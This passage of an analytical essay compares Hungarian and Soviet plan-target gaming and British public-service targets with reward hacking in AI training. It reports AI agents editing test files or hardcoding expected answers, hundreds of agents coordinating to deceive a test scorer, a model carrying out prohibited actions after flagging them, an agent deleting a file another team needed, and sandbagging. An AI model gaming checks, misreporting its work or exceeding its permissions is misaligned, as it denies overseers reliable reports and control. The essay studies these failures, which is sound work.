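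A more basic limitation is that y can be any figure the planners choose to measure. Weitzman assumes, in a footnote, that the materials and the mix of products are fixed, but the Hungarian managers improved their figures by changing them. In the invented mill from the previous section, the manager switched to costly cloth only until gross output reached the target of 9.2 million forints. The new formula rewards every further forint of gross output, so if the mill can get the material, the manager will name a target of 20 million forints and weave only costly cloth. The plan will then be even further from what customers need, although the manager's forecast is honest.

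Weitzman lists output, the profit rate and labour productivity as the main Soviet indicators of the time. But the authorities calculated productivity by dividing output by the number of workers, so a factory that inflated its output also raised its productivity figure.

The CIA's figures for 1977, six years after the reform began, suggest that value targets were still easier to meet than physical ones. But these figures are a poor test of the formula. Weitzman had seen reports that some enterprises did not understand the scheme or could not apply it, and that planners were unsure how strictly to follow it.

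Soviet mathematicians were working on the same problem. In 1969 Vladimir Burkov, at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, founded the theory of active systems. Active systems are organizations whose members have their own goals. Under his "fair play principle", the planner gives each enterprise the plan that would suit it best if its reported data were true, so it gains nothing by lying. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, describes how this work ran parallel to Western research on mechanism design, the theory of how to write rules for self-interested people. In the early years neither side cited the other. In the 1980s Burkov's institute and a group in Kazakhstan used such planning rules in nonferrous metal plants. Like Weitzman's formula, the principle is meant to get honest reports, and the planner still has to decide what to ask for.

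### Targets in British public services

Tony Blair's government introduced an extensive system of targets for British public services in 1998, covering such things as how long patients waited for treatment. Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, asked how far this had reproduced the gaming known from the Soviet Union, and concluded that all three classic types had appeared:

- **Ratchet effects:** managers hold back to protect next year's target.
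- **Threshold effects:** managers have no reason to do better than the target, so those who could do much better ease off.
- **Output distortion:** managers reach the figure at the expense of things it does not cover, or by manipulating what they report.

Hood relied on documents and on interviews with senior civil servants in Whitehall, the centre of British government. These officials were close to the people who set the targets, so they had little to gain by admitting that others were gaming those targets. Like Kornai's interviews, Hood's are better evidence that a practice existed than of how common it was.

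Researchers have since found threshold effects in hospital data. From 2012, an English target required at least 92 per cent of patients waiting for treatment to have waited less than 18 weeks. Between 2015 and 2020, hospitals apparently prioritised some patients because of the 18-week limit.

The British targets also achieved a good deal. Gwyn Bevan, a researcher at the London School of Economics, and Hood had named the policy "targets and terror", because managers who missed their targets could expect to suffer for it. The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's work, had no doubt that the policy worked in England and said waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". The university was promoting its own research, and managers may have produced part of the fall by manipulating the figures. But patients care about waiting times for their own sake, so a hospital that really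 shortens them does some good even if it neglects other things, while a mill that raises its gross output by buying more expensive material may do none.

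## What the case shows about AI systems that optimize a proxy

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated what is now called Goodhart's law in a 1975 work on monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the simpler, better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

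Kornai described a case of the simpler version of Goodhart's law nearly twenty years before Goodhart. He explained who reacts to the target, under what rule and by what means, which neither version of the law does, though he didn't state a general law about measures.

### The book and the nail factories

AI researchers seem not to have used Kornai's book. A web search for its title together with AI terms finds no AI paper or post that cites it, though a search like this can easily miss a footnote. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) covers a closely related subject and cites several economists on incentives, but not Kornai.

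Writers on AI more often tell the story of a Soviet nail factory that made masses of tiny, useless nails when planners set a target for the number, then a few giant ones when the target changed to weight. They usually give no factory name, date or source. Something like it certainly happened, as Khrushchev's complaint about the heavy chandeliers shows. But the nail story is only an illustration, while Kornai had managers and ministry officials describing a rule they worked under.

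The fault is also easier to see in a giant nail, which anyone can tell is useless, than in a coat made of expensive wool. The coat is perfectly good, and an inspector would not know from looking at it that the factory had chosen the wool to reach its target. In one version of the nail joke, the planners finally set the target by value and the factory makes nails of solid gold, which is a caricature of what Kornai found.

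### From the ministry to the training signal

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. NIST, the American standards institute, uses "reward hacking" for the case where training settles on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. The parts correspond to Kornai's roughly as follows:

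| Hungarian light industry | AI training |
|---|---|
| Ministry | Developer who designs the training |
| Enterprise and its manager | Model |
| Cloth that people need | Work that does what the user wants |
| Gross output | Reward or test score |
| Premium at 100 per cent of the plan | Pass mark, such as passing every test |
| Costly cloth chosen to fill the plan | Output that scores well and serves badly |

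The closest match to the costly cloth is probably padding in a model's answers. Wang and Huang note that evaluators often give longer answers higher scores, so a model can learn to write more than the user wants. The extra words raise the score just as bought wool raises gross output. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes an AI player in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race.

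Other cases are more like a false report to the ministry. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set programming tasks in which an agent could write the expected answers into its program or edit the test files. An agent that does this reports success without having made anything, unlike an enterprise that meets its plan with an awkward mix of products.

Once a program passes every test, further improvement earns no more reward, just as the manager of the invented mill earned no extra premium for going beyond 100 per cent. But many scores have no pass mark, so every extra point is rewarded.

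Some of what Kornai found has no clear counterpart in AI systems. A model in training does not bargain with its developer over the target, and it has no quarterly deadline to rush to meet. The ratchet effect has at best a loose counterpart in sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, which Maier and colleagues list among the behaviours researchers have seen in controlled experiments.

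### Which Goodhart effects fit

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which pressure on a proxy can break its link to the goal. Kornai's main finding fits their adversarial type, in which an agent whose aims differ from the authority's breaks the link. One form of this is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to claim the money. The authority ties a reward to a measure, and the agent moves the measure by changing something the authority had overlooked or assumed to be constant. In the mill, that was the cost of the material in each metre of cloth. Gross output was a fair guide to production as long as the mix of cloth stayed the same, but the premium gave the manager a reason to change the mix.

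The causal type fits this case less well. In that type, the authority's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal, as when it builds so many windmills that they slow the wind they need. The ministry acted by paying the premium, but the damage came through the managers' response.

Extremal effects appear when the measure moves far outside the range in which it used to track the goal. The mill is only a marginal example, because its manager switches a tenth of the cloth to the costly kind and then stops. It would be a clear example under Weitzman's bonus formula, which has no ceiling, because the mill would then weave only costly cloth.

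The regressional type occurs even when nobody games the measure. Suppose a score is the sum of real quality and random error, which are independent, follow a bell curve and have the same variance. Outputs that score 4 points above average will then be only 2 points better in real quality on average, and the other 2 points will be random error. Kornai described a different problem, in which managers raised their figures on purpose. But the regressional type affects any developer who picks the highest-scoring of many models, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable when the measure is inexact.

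Plan bargaining and the ratchet don't fit any of the four categories. Bargaining changes the target but not what the measure means. Under the ratchet, a manager who holds back for fear of a higher target makes the figure too low.

### Why effort leaves the unmeasured qualities

Wang and Huang complain that AI researchers have mostly treated reward hacking as a string of separate faults, and that each repair tends to bring a new one. They argue that it follows from the structure of the problem. Their starting point is a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that people shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. The main proof uses four axioms:

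- the work has at least two qualities that matter
- the evaluation covers fewer qualities than matter
- the agent's effort responds to the evaluation
- the agent has limited effort to spend

They also assume that extra effort brings diminishing returns, and that the agent behaves as if it cared partly about the score and partly about the designer's goal. The share that goes to the score is λ, between 0 and 1. If a quality is worth w to the designer and the evaluation rewards it at rate r, its weight in the agent's choices is:

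- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation measures it
- (1 − λ)w if it does not

Under these conditions the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured qualities than the designer would choose, and the result is worth less to the designer.

In an invented example, a developer wants a program to pass its tests, which the developer measures, and to be easy to maintain, which the developer does not measure. Each unit of either quality is worth 1 to the developer, the reward rate is 1, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split of 100 units of effort is 50 on each. With λ at 0.5, the weights are 1 and 0.5, and effort divides in proportion to their squares, so the agent spends 80 on the tests and 20 on maintainability. The result is worth about 5 per cent less than an even split would give. With λ at 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is 23 per cent.

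The proof is valid, but it depends heavily on the assumption about weights. Wang and Huang call their axioms undeniable, and few people would deny the four above. The assumption that the score always pulls the agent some way from the designer's goal is stronger, and anyone who grants it has nearly granted the conclusion. Wang and Huang concede that the distortion shrinks when qualities go together, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

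A fifth axiom extends the argument to agents that use tools, such as a search engine or a database. Each tool can go wrong alone or in combination with another, so the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Suppose a fifth of all pairs of tools interact and the developer can run two checks per tool. With 10 tools, the developer can check all 19 qualities. With 100 tools, there are 1,090 qualities and the developer can check only 200.

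Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking must then get worse without limit, but this does not follow from their model. If 100 qualities go unmeasured in the example instead of one, with λ at 0.5, the measured quality receives about 4 per cent of the effort, down from 80, and the loss falls from 5 per cent to about 0.5. The loss would grow if the reward for the measured quality rose with the number of unmeasured ones, but the axioms don't include that assumption.

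Wang and Huang also offer a conjecture, which they keep separate from their proofs. So far the agent has taken the evaluation as given. They suggest that above some level of capability, an agent would benefit from making its work harder to evaluate. Making the agent more capable could then leave the designer worse off. The argument also assumes that evaluation covers no more, and perhaps less, as agents become more capable, and Wang and Huang say the proof is incomplete.

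Soviet price-setting offers a partial parallel, because planners had more prices to approve than they could check, although no enterprise had set out to overwhelm them. AI agents have already attacked an evaluation directly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test. This single incident can't show whether there is a threshold.

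### How often current agents cheat

The security startup Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 20 models and averaged each model's rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent of runs. According to Faisal, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 per cent. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

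The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Even so, scores that vary this much between models are hard to reconcile with the idea that gaming is equally severe wherever the evaluation is incomplete. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 per cent, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Every developer's evaluation is incomplete, so the differences must come largely from how developers train and test their models.

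### Managers and models

Hungarian managers had their own interests before any ministry set them a target. They wanted the premium and a quiet life, and they would have stopped chasing the premium if the ministry had abolished it. A model has no salary or career, so the part of Kornai's account that depends on a prior conflict of interest applies only weakly to AI. But training on a flawed score shapes a model's dispositions, and these can remain after the score is removed. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. In this respect the problem is harder to fix in AI than it was in Hungary, because correcting the score may not correct the model. Maier and colleagues add that training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its stated objective, so it would be wrong to think of the model as a manager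 who wants only a high score.

Managers usually knew what the planners wanted, and the evidence suggests that misunderstanding the task is not the only reason AI models game their tests either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, in tests by the AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, and in 72 per cent of the episodes of cheating the model had written out a reason for it. Clearer instructions help but do not solve the problem. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that explicit bans cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent on a set of cybersecurity tasks, though some of the remaining cheating took other forms. The resemblance to the managers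 strengthens the lesson that telling people or models what you want is not enough if you reward something else.

The lesson applies less to AI mainly because developers can try again more easily than planners could. A ministry had only one economy and had to wait a quarter to see what a new indicator did, and Hungary abolished its output targets only twelve years after Kornai defended his dissertation. A developer can run the same task a thousand times, close a loophole and retrain. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the test environment cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or almost nine-tenths, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

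But retesting helps only with cheating that somebody detects. Some models that rarely cheated on the benchmark's standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Gabor and colleagues found that an AI judge caught clear cases well and that extra hidden tests added little. The AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its counts as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some instances. If a developer keeps retraining a model until the monitor finds nothing, the monitor becomes another target.

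Fixed prices were part of the problem in Hungary, whereas AI agents mostly work in market economies. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026) models an agent that divides computing capacity between useful work and raising a proxy score. When agents divert capacity to the proxy, firms need fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. An agent whose objective includes profit will then divert less. This gives some reason to expect milder distortion than in a planned economy, but only for agents that respond to profit. The restraint weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, and it is absent during training, when no buyer pays for the output.

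A manager knew only a few ways to game a plan indicator and had limited machines, materials and willingness to take risks. Training an AI system can involve trying an enormous number of outputs, and it reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not anyone understands why. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* points out that a powerful optimizer will in effect seek out the places where the proxy most overstates the goal. The lesson therefore applies more strongly to AI systems, since training may turn up loopholes that no manager would have found.

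How much harm a wider search does depends on the errors in the proxy. Maier and colleagues draw on recent mathematical work which suggests that optimizing a proxy harder keeps helping if extreme errors are rarer than extreme successes, but stops helping and may do damage if they are more common. They think damage is the plausible default for general-purpose AI. Nobody can check this directly, because that would require a measure of the true goal. Karwowski and colleagues could check it in small artificial worlds where they had set the true goal. As they optimized a proxy harder, performance on the true goal eventually fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Their remedy is to stop training before that point, and the cut-off in the Hungarian premium had a similar effect by accident.
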